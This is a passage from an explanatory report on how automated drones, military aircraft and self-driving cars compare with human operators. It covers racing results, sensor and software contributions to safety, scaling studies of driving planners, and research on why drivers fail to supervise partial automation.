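In April 2025, De Croon's group entered a contest in Abu Dhabi without some of the aids that Swift had used. The organizers supplied the drones, allowed only one camera and a motion sensor, and banned motion capture and precise measurement of the course. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group's drone won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. DeGeurin called this the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human pilot in an international racing competition.

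The Delft drone finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarterfinal and 16.59 in the semifinal, and neither opponent has a recorded time. In the final, no time is recorded for the drone or the human. The drone therefore won all three heats against pilots who did not complete the course, which is weak evidence of how it would do in a close race. The pilots' times from other heats are more informative. The two it met in the semifinal and final had tournament bests of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds, so the drone was at least 16% faster than either.

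The drone was less dependable than those times suggest. The team trained several control policies, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. The one that won the separate time trial completed five of its seven flights. It crashed in the other two because hard maneuvers pushed the accelerometer past its limit and produced false readings. The team then had the software replace such readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the next three flights succeeded. The drone could also finish with half of its camera images corrupted. But it could not detect other drones, and in a race among four automated drones it flew into one of them.

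In January 2026, MinChan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, beat an autonomous drone from an Abu Dhabi research institute's team, TII Racing, by five races to four. The organizers' press release in City AM, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), reports that the drone had set the fastest lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds. In the deciding race, it hit a gate and could not recover.

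In the early heats, Kim often let the drone take the lead and then flew cleanly until it crashed, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said Kim's advantage was that he could recover after a fall. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb the sensors enough to make the drone lose control. In a race between four automated drones at the same event, two clipped gates almost immediately, a third spun off course and only one finished.

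### How much better measurements help

Software does much better when equipment in the room gives it the exact position of everything. The racing system in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena with such equipment but was only competitive with a champion in one without it.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to three automated drones against Marvin Schaepper, by then five-time Swiss champion. All the drones had identical hardware. Motion-capture cameras gave the software the positions of its own drone and its competitors, while Schaepper had only his video feed. "Flights" in this table counts each drone separately.

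| Race | Pilot | Flights | Average share of race completed | Fastest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone against the clock | Software | 13 | 100% | 16.07 s |
| | Schaepper | 10 | 100% | 17.11 s |
| One against one | Software | 5 | 100% | 16.28 s |
| | Schaepper | 5 | 53% | 17.09 s |
| Three automated drones against one human | Software | 12 | 92% | 16.64 s |
| | Schaepper | 4 | 58% | 25.78 s |

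Schaepper flew safely alone but often crashed when racing others, which Geles and colleagues attribute to the risks he took while trying to catch up. Their software learned to leave room by training against a varied population of simulated opponents. Policies trained alone all flew the same line, and in simulated four-drone races they collided at the first gate 85% of the time. Even with the new method, the completion rate in simulation fell from about 90% with four drones to 56% with eight.

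The experiment consisted of nine races against one person, and its setup favored the software. Kaufmann and colleagues had called earlier comparisons of this kind unfair because human pilots have only the view from the drone. The experiment still shows that software with near-perfect information can control a drone better than a champion. The Abu Dhabi results suggest that the best software using only onboard sensors is faster than a champion over a clean lap and about even over a long match.

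### Automatic takeoff and landing

Landing is well suited to automation because it is repetitive and has a clear goal. Some early US military drones instead relied on an external pilot, who stood near the runway and flew the aircraft by eye, like a model plane. When the drone flew toward the pilot, a command to turn right made it move to the pilot's left.

Kevin Williams of the US Federal Aviation Administration compared military accident records in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004). Human factors played a part in 47% of accidents involving the Army's Hunter, which used an external pilot. In two-thirds of those, the external pilot made an error during takeoff or landing. The Army's Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically, and human factors played a part in only 21% of its accidents.

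Automation plausibly removed a common kind of error, but these figures do not show how much safer it made landing. They measure the share of accidents attributed to human error, which would also fall if the engine failed more often. The two aircraft also differed in many other ways. A proper test would compare mishaps per landing for the same aircraft landed manually and automatically.

Air Force crews meanwhile landed the larger Predator by hand, using a camera in its nose. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) listed automated takeoff and landing among the proven capabilities that the US military was underusing. It attributed the underuse partly to hurried deployments and operators' lack of trust. The Air Force added automated takeoff and landing to the Predator's successor, the Reaper, in the late 2010s.

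Automatic landing has also worked on an aircraft carrier, which is much harder to land on than a long runway. In July 2013 the Navy's experimental X-47B landed itself on a carrier twice. On a later approach that day it detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield on shore. A demonstration with so few landings cannot show whether the aircraft landed more safely than a Navy pilot would.

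### Ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on something else or unconscious after a hard turn. According to the developers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, such accidents caused about three-quarters of pilot deaths in the F-16. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the system takes control of the aircraft.

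The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this escape path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to meet the ground, the system performs the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until an alert pilot would normally have already acted, because pilots would soon switch off a system that interfered with deliberate low flying. The pilot can also override it.

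The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to its F-16s in 2014 and has since credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In Arizona in 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. A count of saves is often doubtful evidence because the pilot might have recovered in time, but it is more convincing when the flight recording shows an aircraft seconds from the ground and a pilot who is not responding.

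The system never loses consciousness or gets distracted, and it has one narrow job, so it can have an advantage over a healthy pilot without flying better. Its performance is limited by the accuracy of its terrain map and its estimate of the aircraft's position.

### Air combat trials

The best-known example of a program's victory over a fighter pilot took place in a simulator. In August 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s at close range. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

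The rules suited the software, which received the opponent's exact position and movement. A real aircraft would have to obtain these from imperfect sensors. The software also made aggressive head-on passes that Air Force training rules forbid because they risk collision. The human pilot flew with a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the physical sensations of flight. The trial showed that reinforcement learning could produce very good close-range maneuvering, which is a small part of a fighter pilot's work.

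DARPA and the Air Force next put similar software in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. It flew against a crewed F-16 in 2023, with safety pilots aboard who could take control. DARPA said the safety pilots did not need to take control during the dogfights, but did not say who won. The flights are evidence that the software could maneuver near another aircraft within safety rules, but they provide no public comparison of its skill with a human pilot's.

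Purchases of unmanned aircraft have moved ahead of the public evidence on their performance. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first drone "wingmen," unmanned aircraft meant to accompany crewed fighters. Six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026).

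### Endurance and survey at sea

In 2012, the Defense Science Board emphasized that unmanned systems can persist without fatigue and reduce human exposure to danger, and argued that their true value was not in replacing people directly. Work at sea suits these systems well because much of it consists of following straight lines for weeks while recording measurements.

An underwater glider can operate for months because it uses very little energy to move. It pumps fluid to change its buoyancy, and its wings turn the slow sinking and rising into forward motion. It surfaces at intervals to report and receive instructions. In 2009 a Rutgers University glider crossed the Atlantic in 221 days, covering about 7,400 kilometers at an average of 1.4 kilometers per hour. A crewed ship could make the crossing in about a week, but paying a crew to collect measurements at the glider's pace would be too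 expensive.

Two unsuccessful searches for the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in the southern Indian Ocean allow a rough comparison of survey speed. The first, mainly with sonar towed behind ships, covered about 120,000 square kilometers between October 2014 and January 2017. In 2018, Ocean Infinity used up to eight autonomous underwater vehicles from one ship to cover about 112,000 square kilometers in under five months, at least five times as much seabed per month. The difference reflects newer equipment and the number of vehicles working at once, and the searches covered different areas.

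Removing the crew can also allow measurements that would be too dangerous to take with people aboard. In September 2021, an unmanned sailing vessel built by Saildrone sent back video and weather data from inside Hurricane Sam, a Category 4 storm. No responsible captain would take a crew into such a storm, so the vessel was useful even if it handled the waves no better than a good sailor would.

### Lost links, jamming, unclear targets and unplanned missions

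Many unmanned systems depend on a radio link to a distant operator. Rebecca Grant wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2014 that US military drones still switched to true automation only briefly, in emergencies such as a lost link. Reapers over Afghanistan could depend on satellite links because nobody there was seriously trying to disrupt those links. The Defense Science Board had similarly warned that most experience came from places with little threat to the aircraft or their communications.

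Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in its war with Russia. They described extensive Russian jamming of control links and satellite navigation. A drone programmed to return to base when it loses its control link may be unable to find the base if its navigation is jammed too.

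Onboard autonomy can remove the need for a continuous link, but a vehicle without satellite navigation needs another way to determine its position. The racing drones can fly without satellite navigation because they have a map of large, distinctive gates. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their vision system depends heavily on the gates' rectangular shape, whereas people adapt to a new shape without training. A field or a damaged town has no such markers, and the view may change with the weather.

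Searching is harder still when the target is hard to recognize or may not be there. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* describes a wildfire-detection contest in Alaska in the summer of 2026. With less than two hours left in its eight-hour test, Anduril's fleet of autonomous aircraft had failed to detect the first two of its three test fires. No team won the grand prize, although Anduril received $2.2 million. There was no human crew for comparison, so the result shows a limit of the machines but not that people would have done better.

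The Defense Science Board observed that troops often used drones in ways that the engineers had not anticipated and the official requirements did not cover. Grant cited a 1951 list in which the psychologist Paul Fitts gave people the advantage in improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment. She thought most people would still agree.

In the AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest founded by Anduril, all the teams use the same drone with a single camera and do not know the gates' exact positions in advance. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* follows a Czech team at the California semifinal. Its drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and only then looked for the next, which one of its developers compared to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around an apartment. The team finished ninth of 15 and reached the final. A Kazakh team's drone set off at full speed and crashed into the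 frame of the first gate.

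## What sensors, computing and perception contributed to past gains

Early progress in automated vehicles, especially drones, seems to have come mainly from better hardware and better perception, the software that turns raw sensor readings into objects with a position, size and speed. This common explanation fits the past two years less well, because researchers have found large improvements in driving software that receives the same perception data as before. No published study appears to have measured how much each of these causes contributed to the fall in crashes, so any estimate of their shares is a judgment.

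Perception is also distinct from hardware, because it can improve through software alone. For example, a neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera's images can improve without any change to the camera.

### From the 2004 desert race to today's fleets

Cars could follow a highway automatically in the 1990s. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes two Mercedes sedans that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns equipped with cameras in 1994. By 1995 his system could handle 95% of a 1,600-kilometer journey. The cameras were good enough, but the computers were slow, so the software examined only the most important parts of each image. It judged distance from how objects shifted over several frames, which took dangerously long when another car cut in.

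In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. The best entrant, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, got stuck after 7.4 miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course. Stanford University's Stanley won, covering 132 miles in just under seven hours.

New types of sensor explain little of this jump. Stanley carried five laser scanners, a color camera and two radar antennas, but Sandstorm had already carried lidar, radar, cameras and satellite positioning. Miller credits Stanley's software, which combined the readings into one consistent model of the terrain. When dust hid a metal obstacle from the camera and lasers, for example, the radar could still detect it. The teams also had another year and a half to test their vehicles, and the course was different, so even this comparison does not isolate the software's effect.

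Each kind of sensor makes up for a weakness in the others. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses, which gives accurate distances and shapes in daylight or darkness. Radar does the same with radio waves, and though its picture is coarser, it works in fog and measures speed. Only cameras can read signs and tell a red light from a green one. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, which won DARPA's 2007 race through a mock city, had 11 lidars, four radars and several cameras. Together, these sensors let it detect a car partly hidden behind another at an intersection. The sensors cost more than $250,000, and the computers filled the trunk.

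Satellite positioning identifies the street a car is on but is often wrong by several meters, more than the width of a lane. Robotaxis therefore locate themselves by comparing what their sensors detect with a detailed stored map. The map also shows the lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, so the perception software has less to detect, but someone must make the map and keep it up to date.

Learned object detection arrived later than most of the sensors. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest, and within a few years similar networks could find cars and pedestrians in camera images with high accuracy. These networks need fast processors, both to train them and to run them in the car. It is hardest to divide credit between hardware and software for this advance, because the networks and the processors would not have been much use without each other.

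Sensor prices also fell. A leading lidar cost about $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 the same manufacturer offered simpler units for cars at around $500. Cheaper sensors let companies build more vehicles, which is a different gain from fewer crashes per mile.

Waymo has recently reduced the number of sensors on each car. Its sixth-generation system has 4 lidars, 13 cameras and 6 radars, according to *特斯拉被困纯视觉*, a Chinese commentary on Tesla (Eastland, 2026). The previous generation had one more lidar and 16 more cameras. Added sensors therefore can't explain any improvement between the two generations, but better sensors might, so the lower count doesn't prove that software took over the work.

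### Satellite navigation, data links and motion sensors in drones

The case for hardware is stronger for drones. A small four-rotor drone is unstable and would tumble within moments without constant correction from its motion sensors and autopilot. Such sensors were once found in expensive aircraft instruments, but mass production for phones made them tiny and cheap. Their errors cause drift in position, which satellite navigation corrects. Together, the sensors and satellite navigation let a drone hover in place or follow a route without a skilled pilot.

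For large military drones, the satellite data link made the biggest difference to how people worked. Crews in the United States could fly aircraft over another continent, switch between regions as the weather changed, and hand over to a new shift mid-flight. The Defense Science Board reported in 2012 that flying by satellite link needed only a third of the presence near the battlefield that flying by direct radio link did.

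The Board also reported that most unmanned systems had reached about the same accident rate as crewed aircraft. It credited two kinds of equipment, duplicate flight controls and technology for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, along with experience and revised procedures, which reflect people learning to do the job better. It did not estimate how much each contributed.

Drone racing provides more direct evidence about perception. Racing software did much better when equipment in the room supplied the drones' exact positions, so position estimation limited their performance more than steering did. Swift needed good measurements to win, but it also needed a learned control policy.

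### Human and machine sensing compared

Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, compared a driver's eyes with the sensors then in use on automated cars. These are some of his ratings.

| Task | Human eyes | Radar | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Identifying it | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Judging its distance | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
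| Following the lane | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Working in bad weather | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Working in the dark | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |

The ratings are one researcher's judgments and the sensors have improved since, so the table is now mostly of historical interest. In 2017 no single sensor matched a person overall. The eye could resolve details about five times finer than lidar. In daylight a driver could see a pedestrian or an object in the road at 1,000 meters or more, while radar reached about 250 meters and lidar about 200. At night both sensors reached farther than the driver could see, because typical US low-beam headlights showed a pedestrian at only about 75 meters.

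Schoettle concluded that people still had the advantage in sensing, perception and reasoning, while machines were better at reacting quickly, behaving consistently and handling several streams of information at once. This counts against explaining the success of automated cars, at least as of 2017, by an ability to sense the world better than people did.

Reaction time is easy to turn into distance. For a dry road, Schoettle assumed that an alert driver takes 1.6 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard and an automated car takes 0.5 seconds. At 50 km/h (31 mph):

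- Speed: 50 ÷ 3.6 = 13.9 meters per second
- Distance before the driver brakes: 13.9 × 1.6 = 22.2 meters
- Distance before the automated car brakes: 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.9 meters
- Difference: 15.3 meters

Once the brakes are on, both cars need the same distance to stop, v² ÷ (2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the grip between tire and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With Schoettle's dry-road grip of 0.8, this is 12.3 meters, so the total stopping distances are 34.5 meters for the human driver and 19.2 meters for the automated car. If a child runs into the road 20 meters ahead, the automated car stops just in time, while the human driver reaches the child at full speed, before braking.

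The 1.6 seconds comes from research on drivers. Schoettle found no published data on automated cars, so he estimated the 0.5 seconds from conversations with people who knew the technology. If the true figure were 1 second, the saving would shrink to 8.3 meters.

Besides sensing, a quick reaction requires the software to decide that the shape is a child, that the child will enter the car's path, and that braking is better than swerving. Engineers could shorten the reaction time by making the car brake for every doubtful reading, but then it would often stop unnecessarily.

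A human driver who sees a hazard earlier can have as much time to spare as an automated car that reacts faster. Schoettle considered two cars approaching the same intersection on crossing roads at 65 km/h. A driver could see the other car at least 7 seconds before the collision, while an automated car's lidar would detect it just under 6 seconds before. The driver needs almost 3 seconds to stop and the automated car about 1.5, so each has roughly 4 seconds to spare.

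### Whether the avoided crashes fit this explanation

Automatic emergency braking is the best evidence that sensing and fast reactions prevent crashes on real roads. It prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes even though its decision rule is simple. It does worse in the dark and with motorcycles and pedestrians, which are harder to detect, so perception seems to limit its performance.

Better sensing, cautious planning and the absence of impaired drivers could explain Waymo's crash record equally well. Its cars had their largest advantages over human drivers in avoiding single-vehicle crashes and collisions with the vehicle in front, where constant attention and quick braking should help most. But a car that keeps a long gap and obeys the speed limit will also rarely hit the vehicle in front, even if it reacts no faster than a person. Waymo's cars also have no human driver who might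 be drunk or looking at a phone.

Side-impact and angle crashes were also much less common. Many of these happen at intersections, where the car must detect other road users and predict whether they will yield.

Comparing day and night driving might help distinguish between the explanations for Waymo's advantage. If sensing is the main cause, the advantage should grow at night, when lidar works normally and human drivers depend on headlights. But the published comparisons could not match Waymo's miles with human miles driven at the same time of day. Even a clear difference at night would be hard to interpret, because more human drivers are drunk or tired then.

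### The Defense Science Board's diagnosis

The Defense Science Board found that the US military had bought unmanned vehicles faster than it had learned to use them. Research and purchasing had focused on navigation, which let the vehicles reach distant places. Much less effort had gone into perception, planning and cooperation with people, which would make the vehicles useful once they arrived.

The Board traced part of the problem to how the Pentagon bought equipment. Its purchasing milestones dealt mostly with hardware. Developers often treated autonomy software as an afterthought, or assumed they could add it later even if the vehicle lacked suitable sensors or processing power. Contractors usually owned the software, so the military had to go back to the same company for every improvement. The Board recommended buying the software separately from the vehicle, with published interfaces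 and government ownership. The Air Force's 2026 program for drone "wingmen" follows part of that advice by having separate companies compete to supply the autonomy software.

Designers had also neglected the operators. They automated individual functions without working out what this would leave for people to do, and units needed extra staff to work around the gaps. The Board called such designs "brittle," meaning they performed well in expected situations and badly in others. It linked new kinds of failure in more automated systems to deaths from friendly fire. The task force co-chairs' briefing slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), warned of new forms of data overload and of gaps between responsibility and authority.

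The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made these problems worse. No autonomous unmanned system had completed formal operational testing before the military sent it into the field. Troops often first learned to use the systems in combat, and they often lacked spare parts and staffing plans. Predator crews had no high-fidelity simulator. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member, while the Army took three months for the same position.

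The services used working automation inconsistently. The Board's examples were automated takeoff and landing, following a set route, planning a path, and returning to base after losing the radio link. Software that could detect faults or prepare backup plans had been proven in laboratories but was also underused.

The Board's case against "levels of autonomy" followed from this diagnosis. The military services had spent time and money defining levels and then used them as development roadmaps, treating each level as the next goal. The Board thought the services had misread Sheridan's scale, which he devised to describe how a person and a computer share work at a given moment. No single level describes a whole drone mission, because the drone may follow its route automatically while a person selects targets, and that division can change a minute later.

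Such roadmaps also focused attention on the computer rather than on how well the computer and operator perform together. The Board argued that this focus produced brittle designs, raised staffing needs and encouraged commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It also held that people supervise every such machine to some degree, so none is fully autonomous.

Instead of levels, the Board proposed that designers ask three questions about each design: which decisions the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander each need help with, how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission, and what the automation makes worse elsewhere. For example, a plan that is ideal for expected conditions may be hard to revise when something unexpected happens.

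The Board based this diagnosis on briefings, site visits and expert judgment, and finished that work in October 2011. The diagnosis is good evidence that the military's early gains came largely from vehicles, communication links and navigation. The Board did not test how much better software and training would have improved the same vehicles' performance, although it clearly expected a large improvement.

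### Learned planning and larger models

Planning software predicts how other road users will move and chooses the car's path. Researchers can measure its contribution by keeping the perception data the same and changing only the planner.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested how model size affects driving. They trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of human driving. All the models received the same kinds of information: the road layout, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions and movements of nearby road users. The researchers then had models of increasing size drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

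Failures fell along a curve of roughly this form:

failures = a × C^(−b) + K

Here C is the computing power used in training, K is a floor that more computing does not lower, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the failures above the floor by the same percentage. The fitted exponents, 0.63 for model size and 0.44 for training data, imply that using ten times the computing well requires a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples.

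Better sensors cannot explain this improvement, because the inputs did not change. Perception may still help explain the floor. The models' training error also leveled off, and Baniodeh and colleagues suspected this was partly because information was lost between the perception system and the planner. Their failure count also includes driving too slowly, so the curve is not a forecast of crashes.

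*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a planner trained without any examples of human driving. It learned through self-play, in which one program controls every vehicle in a simulation and improves by trial and error. Gigaflow drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometers in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometers.

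Gigaflow then beat the best previous results on three independent benchmarks. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five. The simulator gave Gigaflow the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so the experiment did not test whether a real car could determine them.

Other researchers have struggled to match the result. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two planners in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. On a standard set of simulated routes, their planners scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. They were about a tenth of Gigaflow's size and trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

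Some of the mistakes were pure planning errors. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations by one planner. About 84% came from a difference in how the training and test simulators define running a red light. In the rest, the planner drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because it was penalized only for crossing the line in its own lane during a red light. A better sensor would not have helped, because the planner was already given the color of the light and the position of the line.

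Newer end-to-end systems use a single trained model to go from sensor data to a planned path, which makes perception and planning harder to separate. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained the two partly separately. They first trained a "teacher" model by self-play with exact positions. A "student" model then learned to copy the teacher's driving from simple computer-drawn images, in which cars were plain boxes. Finally, they adapted the student's perception to real camera images and left its planning unchanged.

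In a photorealistic simulator, the same network design scored 33.2 after this training and 20.7 after training on recordings of human drivers, so the difference came from the training. Most of the gain was in the medium-difficulty scenarios, and the score on the hardest ones fell slightly. On average, the car completed only about half of each route.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study at the chipmaker NVIDIA, compared the gains from a larger model with those from extra cameras. It measured accuracy by how closely a model's predicted path matched the human driver's position three seconds later. A larger model needed about 3,000 hours of driving data to match the accuracy that a smaller one reached with 8,192 hours, or 63% less. Going from one camera to three left overall accuracy about the same but improved lane changes and turns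 by 4% to 5%.

The researchers enlarged only the part of the model that processes images and kept the part that plans the path the same size. The result is therefore evidence for the value of better perception software rather than better decision software, and it fits the claim about past gains quite well if "perception" includes software.

More data does not always produce better driving. When Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated highways, performance stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at which point the models left the road about once per kilometer. A larger planning component did not help. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar plateau at around 20,000 training scenes for models that imitate human drivers.

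All these studies measured performance in simulators or against recordings. They show that planning software can improve a great deal without changes to the sensors. It is reasonable to infer that these improvements are now reducing crashes on public roads, but none of the studies measured that.

### Cameras alone or cameras with lidar

Tesla and Waymo disagree about how much software can make up for missing sensors. At a Tesla event in 2019, chief executive Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand." Tesla's head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, argued that people drive using their eyes and brains, and that roads, signs and signals are designed for vision. Cost was also part of the argument. Miller estimates that the sensors and computers on a Waymo car cost perhaps more than $100,000 that year, compared with about $2,000 for Tesla's system. Tesla had also collected over a billion miles of data from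 its customers' cars, about a hundred times as much as Waymo had.

The main objection to relying on cameras is that they need light and do not measure distance directly. Software has to estimate it by comparing images from different cameras or different moments, which works less well at long range or in poor visibility. Glare can hide an object completely. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because their eyes adapt to darkness better than most cameras do, and drivers also use hearing and their sense of motion.

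Waymo's co-CEO said in August 2026 that camera-only systems cannot support full autonomy (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*). Waymo also called the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo has a commercial interest in both claims. Musk's statement in October 2026 that hard-to-see pets were limiting Tesla's robotaxis at night is more telling (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*).

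The crash evidence about relying on cameras alone is weak. Miller cites two fatal crashes, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white trailers. But Tesla did not start removing radar until 2021, so those crashes are poor evidence about cameras alone. A more relevant federal investigation began in October 2024, after four crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. However, people also crash in such conditions, and four cases cannot establish a crash rate.

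Tesla's robotaxis had three crashes in roughly their first 7,000 miles in Austin in 2025. With so few crashes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from one per 800 miles to one per 11,000. Waymo's fleet, which uses lidar, has a far better record, but it also has different software, detailed maps and many more years of testing. Comparing the two records therefore can't show how much adding lidar would reduce Tesla's crash rate.

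The two approaches have also become more alike. Waymo now trains large neural networks for perception, prediction and planning, though it keeps perception and planning separate so that engineers can tell which one failed. Miller reported that Tesla quietly brought back radar in late 2023, but Lambert and Eastland, both writing in 2026, still describe its robotaxis as relying on cameras.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, has built a robotaxi with two perception systems that run in parallel. One uses only cameras and the other only lidar and radar, and the company intends each to drive the car safely on its own. Comparing the two systems' failure rates on the same roads and in the same weather would be a much fairer test of cameras against lidar and radar than comparing Tesla with Waymo.

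## Why drivers fail to supervise partial automation

In a car with partial automation (Level 2), the driver must catch the system's mistakes. Better sensors and software make these mistakes rarer, but psychologists knew long before such cars existed that people are bad at watching for rare mistakes. After a month without trouble, the driver's attention wanders because there has been little to do, and each uneventful trip makes looking at a phone feel safer. If the car then heads for a stopped truck without alerting the driver, the driver has a few seconds to notice, understand and act.

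### Watching a machine that seldom fails

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines. In experiments he published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. The driver of an automated car on a quiet highway has more to look at than Mackworth's volunteers did, but still encounters very few events that require a response.

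Drivers also supervise automation less closely as they come to trust it. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. People caught about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so complacency depended on having other tasks. Drivers of partly automated cars usually have a phone within reach, which can similarly divide their attention.

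In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with help from an expert system, at one of five levels ranging from no help to full automation. The expert system then failed. People who had worked with full automation took longer over their next decisions than those who had worked manually. They had perceived the relevant information about as well as the others but understood it less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people passively watching instead of actively working out the decisions. The loss of understanding was smaller at the intermediate levels, where people still made some of the choices. Nobody in the experiment was controlling a moving car, so it didn't measure how many seconds a driver would lose.

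Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, had already described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not automate. Operators lose skill because they practice less, but they have to step in at the most difficult moments. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good way to check them in real time. Her paper reported no experiment, but its argument has held up well.

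A simple equation shows why more reliable software can make a supervised car more dangerous:

crashes per mile = f × m

The crash rate is f, the rate at which the software makes mistakes that the driver must correct, multiplied by m, the share of those mistakes that the driver misses. Suppose one version of the software makes such a mistake every 1,000 miles, and its wary drivers miss 1 in 1,000 of them. That gives one crash per million miles. A better version makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, but its drivers have relaxed and miss 1 in 50, which gives one crash per 500,000 miles. The crash rate has doubled even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured m well for any car on sale. But m can't rise above 1, so software that makes a mistake only once in two million miles would be safer than either version even if the driver missed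 every mistake.

### Glances, hands and phones on real roads

Researchers can observe drivers by putting cameras in cars and letting people drive as usual. The largest such project on automation is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After 37 months it had recorded 122 drivers over 511,638 miles in 29 vehicles, 23 of them Teslas, according to a later revision of Fridman, Brown and colleagues' *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017). Some drivers used their own cars for more than a year, and others borrowed one for a month. Cameras filmed the driver's face and body and the road ahead, and software classified where the driver was looking.

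In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues used the MIT recordings to study 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off on highways. Autopilot is Tesla's older partial automation system, which mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic. The researchers estimated that 22% of glances downward or toward the center screen lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% after the driver took over. Drivers did not compensate by looking ahead for longer between those glances.

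Lex Fridman's group had reached a more favorable conclusion from the same project in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), finding that drivers remained vigilant enough to take over in difficult situations. The study's 21 drivers covered about 112,000 miles with Autopilot on and disengaged it 18,928 times. The two findings are compatible, because a driver can look away more and still usually look back in time. The distance is also too short to support much of a conclusion about crashes. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four crashes per million miles, a rate that would produce less than half a crash in 112,000 miles.

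*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the newest work by IIHS and MIT, examines how drivers' behavior changes with use. The researchers lent 29 people Volvo S90s with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist for four weeks each. They counted a driver as distracted while handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for something. Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so the researchers analyzed three groups separately. This table gives the share of highway time drivers spent distracted.

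| Group | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
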